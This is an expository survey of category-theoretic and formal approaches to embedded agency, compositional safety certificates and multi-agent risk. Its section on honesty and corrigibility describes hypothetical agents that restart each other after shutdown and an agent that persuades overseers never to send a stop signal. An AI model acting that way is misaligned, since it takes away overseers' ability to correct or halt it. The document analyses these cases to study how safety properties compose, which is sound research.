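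The drawback is that the agent may never act and cannot base its action on the absence of a prediction. A rule such as "go left if no prediction comes, and go right if the prediction is left" isn't monotone, because a later prediction of left would change the move to right. A programmer could add a time limit, but then the predictor would sometimes stop without an answer, as the proof-searching programs in open-source game theory do.

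Domains also explain why string diagrams for ordinary functions don't allow an output wire to loop directly back to an input. Higuchi cites a theorem of Hyland and Hasegawa that, where data can be copied, a consistent way of closing such loops is equivalent to a consistent way of choosing fixed points. No such choice exists for ordinary functions, because some, such as "opposite", have no fixed point.

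### Randomised outputs

If an agent goes left with probability p, doing the opposite means going left with probability 1 − p, and the two probabilities are equal when p = ½. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), which came out of MIRI's research, turns this into a general method. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 'left' with probability above q?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. It must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly q, in which case it may answer at random.

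Suppose the contrarian asks the oracle whether its probability of going left is above ½, then goes right if the answer is yes and left if it is no. If the oracle always said yes, the agent would always go right, so the answer would be wrong. Always saying no would also be wrong, because the agent would always go left. If the oracle says yes half the time, the agent goes left with probability exactly ½, the only case in which the oracle may answer randomly.

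This gives a foundation for game theory in which players have no special status. Each agent treats the others as ordinary parts of its environment, asks the oracle about them and picks the action with the best expected result. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to players who don't know which game they are in. Its theorems concern the "grain of truth" requirement, that each player's beliefs give some probability to what the others are actually doing. This is hard to meet because a strategy that responds well to a class of strategies tends to fall outside that class. The paper constructs a class of strategies that meets the requirement for every computable game, and some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even when the game is unknown. This is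 an answer to one of Demski and Garrabrant's complaints, that an embedded agent's hypotheses leave out the true world.

The strategies are only limit-computable, which means that an algorithm can approximate them with answers that eventually settle, but in general nobody can tell when they have settled. An agent with a deadline therefore cannot rely on the approximation. The contrarian also learns very little from its oracle, since the only consistent prediction is a coin toss.

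### A delay of one step

A Moore machine avoids the contradiction because its input affects only its next state. If the state is the agent's last action and each update reverses it, the contrarian goes left, right, left, right and so on. Some programming languages enforce the same delay through guarded recursion, in which a definition may refer to its own value only one step later. Every such definition has exactly one solution, so the agent needs neither ⊥ nor randomness.

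But the agent now reads a record of its previous action, which is wrong every time as a prediction of its next one. A delay can be tolerable for a controller that acts repeatedly, although it widened the thermostat's temperature swing. Adding a delay helps less with a single decision such as Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has to be right about an action that hasn't happened yet.

Lawvere's theorem shows that all these options respond to one obstacle, but it does not favour any of them. It also shows that a modeller who keeps definite outputs, perfect prediction and an immediate response has to give up something else. Restricting copying would also block the proof, because the proof uses each description twice, once as the agent and once as the agent's input. This restriction is little help with software, which is easy to copy.

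### Cartesian frames

MIRI produced its own category theory about the boundary between agent and world. A Cartesian frame, as defined by Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, has a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that takes one of each and returns a possible world from a set W:

A × E → W

Mathematicians already knew these objects as Chu spaces, and Garrabrant interpreted them as agents. A frame has no built-in inputs, outputs or time. According to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the aim is to derive these notions from the table of worlds, and to treat the division into agent and environment as one way of viewing an embedded world instead of a feature of it.

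Garrabrant's first example has a person who may carry an umbrella and weather that may be rainy or sunny.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | Umbrella in rain | Umbrella in sun |
| Leave it at home | No umbrella in rain | No umbrella in sun |

An agent can ensure a fact if some row contains only worlds where the fact is true, and can prevent it if some row contains only worlds where it is false. An agent that can do both controls the fact. The person in the table controls whether there is an umbrella, but not whether anyone gets wet. An agent observes a fact if its choices can depend on that fact. This means that for any two options, the agent also has an option that gives the same result as the first when the fact is true and the same result as the second when it is false. The person in the table has no such conditional options, and so observes nothing.

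The same four worlds allow many other boundaries. The fifth row of the following table is a variation on Garrabrant's examples.

| Agent | Options | Controls | Observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Carry or leave | The umbrella | Nothing |
| Person who sees the weather first | Carry, leave, match the weather, defy it | The umbrella, or whether it matches the weather | The weather |
| The weather | Rain or sun | The weather | Nothing |
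| Person and weather together | All four worlds | Everything | Nothing |
| Person who can only match or defy | Match or defy | Whether the umbrella matches the weather | Nothing |
| Bystander | One | Nothing | Everything |

An agent with a single option can trivially carry out every conditional plan, because all its plans are the same, which explains the odd-looking last row. Adding a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the person is born, produces a similar oddity. The person then controls nothing, because no choice prevents the meteor, yet counts as observing whether it strikes. Garrabrant handles such cases with an operation called "assume", which removes columns. Assuming no meteor removes the third column, so the person controls the umbrella again.

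Garrabrant proves that no agent can observe what it controls, provided the environment has at least one option. Suppose an agent could do both for some fact. Since it controls the fact, it has one option that ensures the fact and another that prevents it. Since it also observes the fact, it has a third option, the contrarian again, which acts like the preventing option if the fact is true and like the ensuring option if the fact is false. Whichever option the environment takes, the fact would then be false if it is true and true if it is false, which is a contradiction. It follows from the definitions alone that an agent in a Cartesian frame cannot observe its own choice and still have a choice. The theorem avoids the paradox, but it also excludes agents that foresee what they will do.

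Maps between frames run in both directions, as lenses do. A map from one frame to another sends the first agent's options forward to the second agent's and the second environment's options back to the first's, so that both routes lead to the same world. Unlike the backward map of a lens, this one doesn't depend on what the agent chose. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, use such maps to define subagents, which may share parts with other agents in a way that the players of a standard game cannot. There are two basic kinds:

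- An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options. A driver who can take the seaside road, the highway or a country road, and who then promises to avoid the country road, becomes an additive subagent of the earlier driver.
- A multiplicative subagent is like one member of a team. Its environment contains the team's environment and the choices of its teammates.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent relation combines the two, with the larger agent first giving up some options and then handing some of the remaining choices to its environment. They also define operations that move a choice across the boundary between agent and environment in either direction. For example, handing the weather's choice to the environment turns an agent made up of a person and the weather into the person alone. By contrast, game theory and active inference usually fix the boundary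 once.

### Where the frames stopped

The 2021 paper lists probability and utility as missing from the framework and suggests that utility will be easier to add. Without probability, nobody can yet state within the framework that an agent maximises expected utility. The frames describe what an agent could do, not what it will or should do. Rohin Shah, summarising the work in the Alignment Newsletter, presented it as a way of thinking about agency and warned against expecting a method for finding agents inside a neural network. The theory starts from choice, so someone has to decide which parts of the world count as choosing before there is a frame to study.

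Newcomb's problem shows why that decision matters. Garrabrant and colleagues write it as a two-by-two table, with "one box" and "two boxes" as rows and "full" and "empty" as columns. If the predictor is perfect, two of the four cells can never occur, but a frame assigns a world to every combination. A modeller could instead use a single column, "the predictor is right", with entries of a million dollars for one box and a thousand for two. The first table favours taking both boxes and the second favours taking one, so the modeller settles the dispute by choosing a diagram, as with the wiring of open games.

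Garrabrant made a related criticism in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021). He said he was dissatisfied with the frames because they assume that one can vary the agent and the environment independently. He wanted to derive that independence, so he developed finite factored sets, a theory of the ways a set of worlds can split into independent factors.

The umbrella example shows why this might help. Suppose the person carries the umbrella 80% of the time, whatever the weather. Then the umbrella matches the weather 80% of the time in rain and 20% in sun. Only carrying is independent of the weather, so the data are evidence for a boundary where the choice is whether to carry. If matching had been independent instead, they would have been evidence for a boundary where the person can only match or defy the weather. At exactly 50%, the data fit both boundaries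 equally well. Garrabrant makes the same argument with numbers and colours and calls it a "proof of concept" for inferring good concepts from data.

Outside MIRI, the frames had some contact with applied category theory. The programme of Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions*, for instance, included a talk by Stuart Armstrong connecting the frames to his generalised models. Garrabrant had hoped that a sizeable group of researchers would use the frames as routinely as the standard picture of an agent exchanging signals with an environment, but he moved on from them within a year.

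### Boundaries that move

A frame's boundary changes only when a modeller applies an operation to the frame. Other constructions let the boundary change while the system runs. In structured active inference, an agent's possible inputs depend on its configuration, such as whether its eyes are open. Smithe goes further by making the wiring an output. Given two interfaces q and r, Smithe defines a third, [q, r], whose configurations are the ways of wiring a system with interface q into one with interface r. A system with interface [q, r] can output a different wiring at each step, depending on its state. A manager agent with such an interface can rearrange the agents below it.

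Smithe's "meta-agents" apply the idea to whole agent designs. Each configuration of a meta-agent's interface contains an interface, a set of states and a generative model, and its actions change one design into another. A plan is then a sequence of redesigns, such as adding a variable to the model or removing one. Smithe speculates that such an agent, by minimising free energy, would look for the design that best explains its observations.

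Smithe's formula ranges over all interfaces and all models, which are too many to form a set, so anyone building a meta-agent has to choose a smaller menu of designs. To include the meta-agent's own design, the menu has to list codes for designs instead of the designs themselves, just as programs that read each other need source code.

In 2022 Brandon Shapiro and David Spivak defined dynamic versions of categories, monoidal categories and operads. The boxes in an ordinary wiring diagram have fixed contents, but those in a dynamic one contain what Spivak calls "morphisms that change in time", and what flows through a connection can change that connection. One of their examples is a prediction market. Suppose two forecasters start with equal wealth and put the chance of rain at 80% and 40%. The market's forecast, weighted by wealth, is 60%. If it rains and the bets pay out in line with Bayes'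 rule, the first forecaster's share of the wealth becomes 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6, or two thirds, and the second's falls to one third. The first forecaster's prediction then counts twice as much as the second's in the next day's forecast.

This rule for changing the wiring is compositional in a strong sense. Suppose the two forecasters form a firm that trades in a larger market. Multiplying the firm's updated share of the market by each forecaster's updated share of the firm gives the same market share that the forecaster would have if everyone had traded in one large market from the start, because the firm's forecast cancels out. Shapiro and Spivak's definitions require this agreement between nested and flat descriptions, and their other main example, the training of deep neural networks, also satisfies it.

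These methods answer part of the objection from embedded agency. The boundary can now move, but the modeller still has to specify where it can go, and each interface is exact at every moment. The forum post *some summaries of agent foundations work 1* describes a different approach, in which Andrew Critch defines an organism's boundary as a set of variables that only approximately separates inside from outside. The more information enters from the environment without passing through these variables, the worse the organism's decision rule predicts its behaviour. Neither lenses nor Cartesian frames have a comparable measure of how well a boundary fits.

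### Limited computation, self-modification and trust

An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it has to reason with limited computation. None of the constructions above accounts for how much computation reasoning takes. Domain theory distinguishes a program that halts from one that doesn't, but not a fast program from a slow one. In a category whose arrows are functions, two programs that compute the same function are the same arrow. A modeller could choose a category that counts steps, as the two cooks' schedules required, but the frameworks described here provide only the notation for this.

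The main result on this problem is logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 as part of MIRI's work in logic and probability. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and it treats those probabilities as prices. Roughly, the prices are good if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves that an algorithm can meet this standard and that many other desirable properties follow from the standard. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but the theorem applies to reasoners with finite resources, and the categorical work has nothing equivalent.

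There are somewhat stronger results on self-modification. Kleene's recursion theorem, which Higuchi discusses as a relative of Lawvere's, shows that if a computable procedure rewrites every program into some program, at least one program behaves exactly the same after the rewrite as before. That program need not be useful, and it may never produce any output. Shapiro and Spivak's examples add results for systems that change themselves by a fixed rule. Smithe's meta-agents provide a notation for an agent that chooses its own changes in pursuit of a goal, but no theorem that the goal survives the redesign.

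Trust in a successor is the hardest of the three. MIRI's 2013 work on "tiling agents" studied an agent that acts only when it can prove an action will achieve its goal. Before building a successor that follows the same rule, the agent must prove that the successor's proofs are reliable. By Löb's theorem, a consistent agent can prove this only for a successor whose axioms are weaker than its own, so the axioms would have to weaken with each generation. Yudkowsky and his co-author avoided the obstacle in some well-behaved settings but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

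Category theory has so far clarified this obstacle but not removed it. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* lists Löb's paradox among the arguments that fit Lawvere's pattern. Cartesian frames can represent a successor bound by a promise as an additive subagent, but they specify only the successor's options. A successor that keeps the promise may still use its remaining options to pursue the wrong goal. Smithe has proposed certifying goals before an agent pursues them. This would address the problem directly, but the proposal is still undeveloped and would need a certifier able to judge a more capable agent.

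## Safety certificates that survive composition

Nobody yet knows how to certify an agent's goals, but engineers can certify simpler properties, for example that a tank never overflows or that a line of vehicles settles down after one brakes. Some of these certificates compose, meaning that proofs about the parts can be combined into a proof about the whole.

In assume-guarantee reasoning, a component's certificate is a proof that its outputs satisfy a guarantee as long as its inputs meet a stated assumption. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (Filippidis and Murray, 2015) gives the example of a fridge, which can preserve food only if the plug supplies power without interruption.

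### Promises that depend on other promises

Filippidis and Murray trace the idea to Tony Hoare's logic for programs. A proof in that logic shows that if one condition holds before a program runs, another will hold when it finishes. But the computer that controls a nuclear reactor isn't supposed to finish, so its designers need guarantees about how it behaves while it runs. Misra and Chandy introduced assumptions and guarantees of this kind for distributed systems in 1981. Amir Pnueli's *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1985) then expressed them in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually".

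One motive for checking processes separately was the "state explosion problem" described by Grumberg and Long (1994), in which the number of states in a system of parallel processes generally grows exponentially with the number of processes. Ten machines with ten states each have 100 states to check separately, but ten billion joint states.

Combining promises risks circular reasoning. According to *Composing Specifications*, the rules for combining them are subtle because a component's promise applies only while its surroundings work properly, and those surroundings include the other components. Filippidis and Murray use an example in which Alice promises that if she sees Bob act, she will act later, and Bob promises the same about Alice. If neither ever acts, both have kept their promises.

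Circular assumptions are less of a problem when each component guarantees that something bad never happens and takes one step to respond to its inputs. If every guarantee holds now, every assumption holds now, so every guarantee will still hold one step later. By induction, the guarantees hold forever if they hold at the start. This argument doesn't work for a guarantee that a component will eventually act, because each component can wait forever for the others.

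### Certifying a tank and a valve

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, apply the method to Moore machines. Take a machine with readout r and update u. The modeller chooses a predicate φ that picks out the safe states, an assumption α about the inputs and a guarantee γ about the outputs. The machine is certified if two implications hold for every state s and input i:

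φ(s) and α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i))
φ(s) ⇒ γ(r(s))

The first implication means that a machine in a safe state stays in a safe state if its input meets the assumption. The second means that a machine in a safe state produces an output that meets the guarantee.

A water tank illustrates this, though the example is not from the paper. The tank holds 100 litres. At each step, a drain removes 5 litres, or whatever is left if there is less, and then water flows in through a valve. Anyone can request any flow, but the valve lets in at most 5 litres per step.

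| | Tank | Valve |
|---|---|---|
| State | Level L | Current flow f |
| Input | Inflow i | Requested flow d |
| Update | max(L − 5, 0) + i | min(d, 5) |
| Output | L | f |
| Safe states (φ) | L ≤ 100 | f ≤ 5 |
| Assumption (α) | i ≤ 5 | None |
| Guarantee (γ) | L ≤ 100 | f ≤ 5 |

For the tank, the first implication holds because the new level is at most 95 + 5 = 100. For the valve, it holds because min(d, 5) is at most 5. The second implication is immediate in both cases.

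The wiring also needs a certificate, which again consists of two implications:

- The parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the whole system's inputs, must imply every part's assumption.
- The parts' guarantees must imply the guarantee for the whole.

The valve's guarantee, f ≤ 5, is exactly what the tank assumes, and the tank's guarantee is the one wanted for the whole system. Capucci and Myers prove that certified machines connected by certified wiring form a certified machine. So if the level starts at 100 or below and the flow at 5 or below, the tank never overflows, whatever flow anyone requests. An engineer can replace the valve with any other component that guarantees at most 5 litres per step without rechecking the tank. The wiring check fails if the new valve guarantees only 6.

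The proof of this rule is short because the implications have the same form as the machine's two functions. A certified Moore machine is a Moore machine in a category whose objects are sets with a predicate. Wiring machines together is composition of lenses, so the rule for certificates is composition of lenses in that category.

A second rule carries certificates back along maps between machines. Suppose a more detailed model of the tank tracks the amounts of hot water h and cold water c, and the drain removes them in proportion. Adding the two amounts gives a map from the detailed tank to the simple one. The rule then gives the detailed tank a certificate with the predicate h + c ≤ 100 and the assumption that the hot and cold inflows together are at most 5. An engineer can therefore prove a detailed model safe by proving safety for a simpler model that it maps to.

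The wiring rule can't certify the thermostat's range of 18 to 21 degrees from separate certificates for the room and the controller. In normal operation, the room is sometimes at 21 and the stored reading is sometimes 18. If both happened at once, the heater would be on and the room would warm to 22. This never happens, but separate predicates on the two machines that allow both values also allow the combination. An engineer could instead treat the whole thermostat as one machine, with a predicate on pairs of values, or use the version in which the wiring itself compares the temperature with 20. Capucci and Myers let an assumption depend on the component's current output, so the room's certificate can include the assumption that the heater is on at 19 degrees and off at 20. The wiring ensures this, and the room stays between 19 and 20.

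### Lyapunov functions and input-to-state stability

A yes-or-no certificate stops applying as soon as an assumption fails. If 8 litres reach a full tank in one step, the level rises to 103, and the certificate gives no bound on the level after that. Control theorists have certificates whose guarantees weaken more gradually.

A Lyapunov function gives every state of a system a number that is zero at an equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and always falling as the system moves. If it falls fast enough for its size, the system must approach the equilibrium, and nobody has to solve the system's equations to show this. Input-to-state stability, a notion due to Eduardo Sontag, extends the idea to open systems. Such a system returns to equilibrium when left alone, and a small input can push it only a small distance away. The certificate is a function φ on the states for which

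rate of change of φ(x) ≤ α(a) − κ(φ(x))

Here α(a) measures the size of the input a, and κ is a function that starts at zero and increases without limit. For example, if x changes at the rate −x + a and φ(x) = x², then the rate of change of x² is −2x² + 2xa. This is at most −x² + a², because 2xa is never more than x² + a². So x² falls whenever |x| > |a|.

Capucci and Myers fit this into their framework by letting predicates take numbers as values, with "at least as large as" in place of "implies". The numbers for separate systems add. Suppose a second system y changes at the rate −y + x, so that the first system is its input. By the same calculation, the rate of change of y² is at most −y² + x². Adding the two bounds gives

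rate of change of (x² + y²) ≤ a² − y²

The x² terms have cancelled. All of the first system's decay has gone to cover the disturbance it causes in the second, so the bound no longer shows that x dies away. Halving the second function solves the problem, because

rate of change of (x² + y²/2) ≤ a² − x²/2 − y²/2

In this framework, a function called the slack records how much decay a connection uses up. Slacks add when systems compose, and the combined system is input-to-state stable only if some decay is left over. Because this has to be checked, the rule for stability is less automatic than the one for tanks and valves. Sontag had already shown that input-to-state stable systems compose in sequence, but the framework derives this from the algebra of wiring, which is new.

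### Two stable systems that diverge together

Connecting systems in a loop is riskier than connecting them in sequence. Suppose each of two systems keeps half its value at every step and adds k times the other's:

x′ = 0.5x + ky
y′ = 0.5y + kx

Each system's value halves at every step when it runs alone, so it is stable whatever k is. If the two systems are connected and start at the same value, each step multiplies both values by 0.5 + k. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the pair, so the pair settles if k is below 0.5.

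| k | Largest eigenvalue | Value of each after 20 steps, starting from 1 | Gain of each system | Product of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 1.44 |

A system's gain measures how strongly it responds to its input. If y stayed at 1, x would settle where x = 0.5x + k, which gives x = 2k, so the gain is 2k. The small-gain condition requires the product of the gains around the loop to be below 1. Here the product is 4k², so the condition holds exactly when k is below 0.5, which is also when the eigenvalue is below 1. *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (2020) explains that the condition gets its name because it holds whenever the gains are small enough.

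Assume-guarantee reasoning gives the same answer. For the first system to guarantee |x| ≤ B as long as |y| ≤ C, 0.5B + kC must be at most B. With k = 0.4, C can be as large as 1.25B, so both systems can guarantee the same bound. With k = 0.6, C can be at most 0.83B, and by symmetry B can be at most 0.83C. No positive bounds satisfy both requirements, so neither system can guarantee the bound that the other assumes.

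The slack check plays the same role in Capucci and Myers's framework. If x changes at the rate −x + cy and y at the rate −y + cx, each system has gain c. With x² and y² as the certificates, the connections use up a fraction c² of the decay, so some decay remains exactly when the product of the gains, c², is below 1.

The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. If the second system subtracts 0.6 times the first instead of adding it, the product of the gains is still 1.44, but each step multiplies x² + y² by 0.61, so the pair settles. Gains measure only the size of an influence, so the condition doesn't account for two influences opposing each other.

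A network can be unstable even when every pair of systems in it is stable. Suppose the systems form a line, and at each step every system keeps half its value and adds 0.3 times each neighbour's. Two connected systems are stable, with a largest eigenvalue of 0.8. Four in a line are also stable, at 0.985, but five are unstable, at 1.02. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, use a condition that avoids this problem. For each system, the fraction it keeps and the fractions it takes from its neighbours must add up to less than 1, by a margin that is the same for the whole network. A system in the middle of this line fails because its sum is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1. With a coupling of 0.24, the sum is 0.98 and a line of any length is stable.

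### Certificates for neural controllers

Researchers have used these conditions to certify large groups of neural networks that control vehicles, drones or power grids. In *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*, Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023) train a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function for each subsystem. Each Lyapunov function has to fall whenever it is large compared with those of the subsystem's neighbours. They prove that the whole network then settles, and they apply the method to networks of up to 100 subsystems. They also prove that controllers certified for five trucks work for any longer line, because each truck in the longer line has the same kind of neighbours as some truck in the short one.

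Training a network to satisfy a condition doesn't prove that it does so everywhere. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a verifier, a program that searches for a state where the condition fails. If it finds one, they train further on states near the failure and run the verifier again, until no failures remain. They aim for string stability, meaning that a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes down a line of vehicles. In one simulation, a large, slow disturbance grew 4.6-fold from one vehicle to the next under the original controller, while the verified controller kept the factor at or below 0.993. For a line of 50 vehicles, training and verifying every part separately did not finish within four hours. Verifying only one vehicle from each equivalent group cut the total time to about 18 minutes.

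Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, add a guarantee that vehicles or robots avoid collisions on the way to their goals. They trained and verified controllers and certificates for a platoon of three vehicles in about 37 minutes, then reused them for 300. But their theorem about reuse, as stated, requires a one-to-one map from the new system into the old one, which is impossible from 300 vehicles to three. Their stability condition also depends on the whole table of influences between vehicles, and such a condition can hold for a short line and fail for a longer one, as the line of five systems shows. The claim about 300 vehicles therefore needs a further argument, such as a limit on the total influence each vehicle receives. All the tests were simulations, and the paper leaves communication delays, outside disturbances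 and real robots to later work.

### Finding the predicates

Assume-guarantee reasoning for Moore machines dates back at least to Grumberg and Long's work in the 1990s. Capucci and Myers contribute a single algebra that includes both the wiring rule and the rule for maps and covers several kinds of machine. To move from ordinary machines to nondeterministic ones, for example, a modeller only has to specify when a set of possible next states counts as safe, and the most natural choice is to require that all of them are safe. Certificates for differential equations need a separate construction because the general one does not allow for slack. Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations to future work, and they also hope to go beyond properties of the form "the system always stays safe" to more general properties of a system's whole history.

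The algebra doesn't supply the predicates, and the obvious ones often fail. Suppose the 100-litre tank has a pump instead of a drain. The pump removes 10 litres in a step if the level was above 80 one step earlier, and the inflow is still at most 5. If the tank starts empty with the pump off, it never overflows. But "the level is at most 100" doesn't satisfy the first implication, because a full tank with the pump off would rise to 105. That state never occurs, so the proof needs a predicate that excludes it. The predicate "the level is at most 90, and at most 85 if the pump is off" works. With the pump off, the level rises to at most 90, and the pump stays off for another step only if the level was 80 or below, so that it rises to at most 85. With the pump on, the level falls to at most 85.

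Such a predicate is an inductive invariant, and finding one for a large system is hard. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) split a system into components, give each component an assumption and a guarantee, and look for an invariant for each component separately. Together, the local invariants form an invariant for the whole system. They used this method to find an invariant semi-automatically for a MongoDB protocol that keeps copies of a database consistent. No existing automatic method could handle this protocol. The assumptions and guarantees describe the actions that components share over time. A contract like that could express the guarantee that the thermostat's controller actually meets, which is that the heater is on exactly when the previous reading was below 20.

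The assumptions and guarantees also have to be found. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020), in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, observe that researchers had studied this much less than how to use contracts, and that it is especially hard when components depend on one another in a loop. For linear systems, they describe contracts with adjustable parameters and measure how far a set of contracts is from fitting together. The parameter values that make the contracts fit together form a convex set, so an optimiser can move steadily towards them by solving a small problem for each component. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) also covers nonlinear systems, but only over a fixed number of steps, and it checks given components without designing their controllers. All these methods still need a person to state what the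 system is for. Filippidis and Murray's algorithm can add the assumptions that agents need in order to cooperate, but if their goals conflict, it only reports the conflict, because resolving it would change what the designer intended.

### The model and the world

A certificate is a proof about a model, and the real system may differ from that model. Zhou and colleagues address part of this gap by verifying a learned model of each vehicle and requiring the stability condition to hold with a margin. The margin covers the largest error they measure on a grid of test points, plus an allowance for errors between the points. The allowance depends on how sharply the real vehicle's behaviour can change between nearby states, which they assume is known from physics.

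No such margin covers an influence that the modeller left out. The tank's certificate assumes that all its water arrives through the valve, so rain can make an uncovered outdoor tank overflow even though every step of the proof is correct.

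## Properties that are lost when agents are combined

A certificate that a tank never overflows is convenient because it forbids one kind of event, and each component can satisfy its part of the guarantee one step at a time. Alignment researchers also want agents to finish what they start, keep secrets, make good decisions, serve their users, tell the truth and accept correction. Only some of these properties carry over from the members of a group to the whole group.

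| Property | If every member has it, does the group? |
|---|---|
| Never doing a forbidden thing | Yes, if the members' promises fit together |
| Eventually doing a required thing | Not if the members wait for one another in a circle |
| Keeping secrets | Often in sequence, but not in general when there is feedback |
| Optimality | Yes, if no member's payoff depends on the others' choices |
| Serving one's own user | Not in general, and the group may fail every user |
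| Honesty | Yes for making only true statements, no for not misleading people |
| Accepting correction | Only if the definition covers how agents treat one another |

### Promises and secrets

Agents can keep promises that something will eventually happen without anything happening. If Alice and Bob each promise to act only after the other does, neither has to act. Filippidis and Murray describe two remedies. Stark's proof rule covers promises with no circular dependencies, and a later rule by McMillan allows some circular reasoning.

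Even a guarantee that a component will never do something needs careful wording when it depends on the component's surroundings. Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* considers a guarantee that a component behaves well, on the assumption that its surroundings do. Read as a plain "if", this allows the component to misbehave first, as long as its surroundings misbehave later, because the assumption is then false. Their stronger version requires the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption.

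Secrecy is a different kind of property, because nobody can tell from a single run of a system whether it keeps secrets. Non-interference, the standard formal version, requires that secret inputs not affect what the public can see. Suppose one machine publishes random digits and another publishes its secret input. Only the first keeps the secret, although it could by chance publish anything that the second publishes. McLean (1994) concludes in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* that Abadi and Lamport's composition rules do not cover such properties.

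McLean proves that several versions of non-interference still hold when systems run side by side or in sequence, but they can fail when there is feedback. In a simplified form of his main example, taken from Daryl McCullough, two machines process secret jobs. When a public order to cancel arrives, an idle machine announces "nothing to cancel" half the time, and a busy one stays silent. If each machine works fast enough to always be idle when the order arrives, its announcements reveal nothing.

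Now suppose each machine passes its finished jobs to the other. A secret job then circulates forever, so one of the machines always has it. The two machines both make the announcement a quarter of the time when there is no secret job, but never when there is one. Anyone who sees two announcements therefore learns that there is no secret job. Separately, the machines leak nothing, but together they can leak about 0.16 bits per cancellation (McLean gives 0.17), where one bit would fully reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question.

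Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference is preserved when systems are connected without feedback, and found a way to connect systems with feedback that also preserves it. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two programs can each meet the condition that practical tools such as JSFlow enforce, yet be insecure when they run in parallel.

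A stronger property, McLean's "separability", is preserved by all three kinds of connection, including feedback. It requires that the secret half of any run could have occurred with the public half of any other run, so public events cannot affect secret ones. A separable system could not, for example, record public activity in a log that it sends out on a secret channel. Agents that hold conversations are connected by feedback, so their designers would face this trade-off between preserving security and allowing public events to affect secret ones.

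### Ten agents and a shared resource

The section on open games showed that players who each make the best choice available to them can still do badly together. The same can happen to agents that faithfully serve different people.

Suppose ten agents each serve one user and share a resource, such as a well. If an agent draws one more unit, its own user gains 5, and each of the ten users, including its own, loses 1. Let xᵢ be 1 if agent i draws the extra unit and 0 if it does not. User i's payoff is then

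uᵢ = 5xᵢ − (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀)

Drawing the unit raises the payoff of the agent's own user by 5 − 1 = 4 but lowers the group's total by 10 − 5 = 5. A faithful agent therefore draws it, whatever the others do. When all ten agents do so, each user gains 5 and loses 10, which leaves every user 5 worse off than if no agent had drawn. More loyal or more capable agents would not help.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that aligning agents with different people does not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. In the GovSim benchmark, which they describe, 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution, and even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. These failures may reflect poor judgement as well as bad incentives, unlike the failure of the ten agents at the well,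 who make no mistakes.

A shared goal removes the conflict but doesn't guarantee success. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule works well when everyone follows it, but the two models together failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

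### Honesty and corrigibility

The frameworks described here contain no composition theorem for honesty or for corrigibility, which is an agent's willingness to let its overseers correct it or shut it down. What such a theorem could show depends on how each property is defined.

A narrow kind of honesty composes easily. If every agent in a firm makes only true statements, so does the firm, because the requirement only rules out false statements. It is harder to ensure that the firm doesn't mislead people. Suppose a firm's complaints agent knows that a heater has caught fire, and its sales agent, who hasn't heard, tells a customer that it knows of no faults. Neither agent has lied, but the firm has misled the customer. A definition of honesty for groups would have to specify what a group counts as knowing when its members know different things, and when an agent must pass on what it knows.

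Corrigibility can be lost when agents are combined. Suppose two agents each shut down when their own overseer orders it, and each restarts the other if it stops. Both obey every order they receive, but an overseer who shuts one down can't keep it off while the other is running. A definition of corrigibility would therefore have to cover how an agent responds to the shutdown of other agents, including any copies or helpers it has started, and whose order counts when overseers disagree.

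Part of corrigibility could be expressed as an ordinary assume-guarantee promise. For instance, an agent could promise to forward any stop signal it receives to everything it has started and then do nothing more, and never to restart an agent that someone has stopped. But an agent could keep this promise and still persuade its overseers never to send the signal, so the promise leaves out much of what people want from corrigibility.

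### Generative effects

Elie Adam and Munther Dahleh developed a general theory of what a whole does that its parts, observed separately, do not show. Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *Generativity and Interactional Effects*, write s ∨ s′ for the combination of two systems s and s′. A "veil" φ is a map that keeps only what an observer chooses to look at. The veil sustains generative effects if, for some pair of systems,

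φ(s ∨ s′) ≠ φ(s) ∨ φ(s′)

In the power grid example, the veil hides everything about a plan except whether it links North to South. Under any veil, a larger system must show at least as much as a smaller one, and every observation must have a simplest system that explains it. A companion paper, *On the mathematical structure of cascade effects and emergent phenomena*, identifies this structure with a Galois connection, a well-studied pairing of maps between ordered sets.

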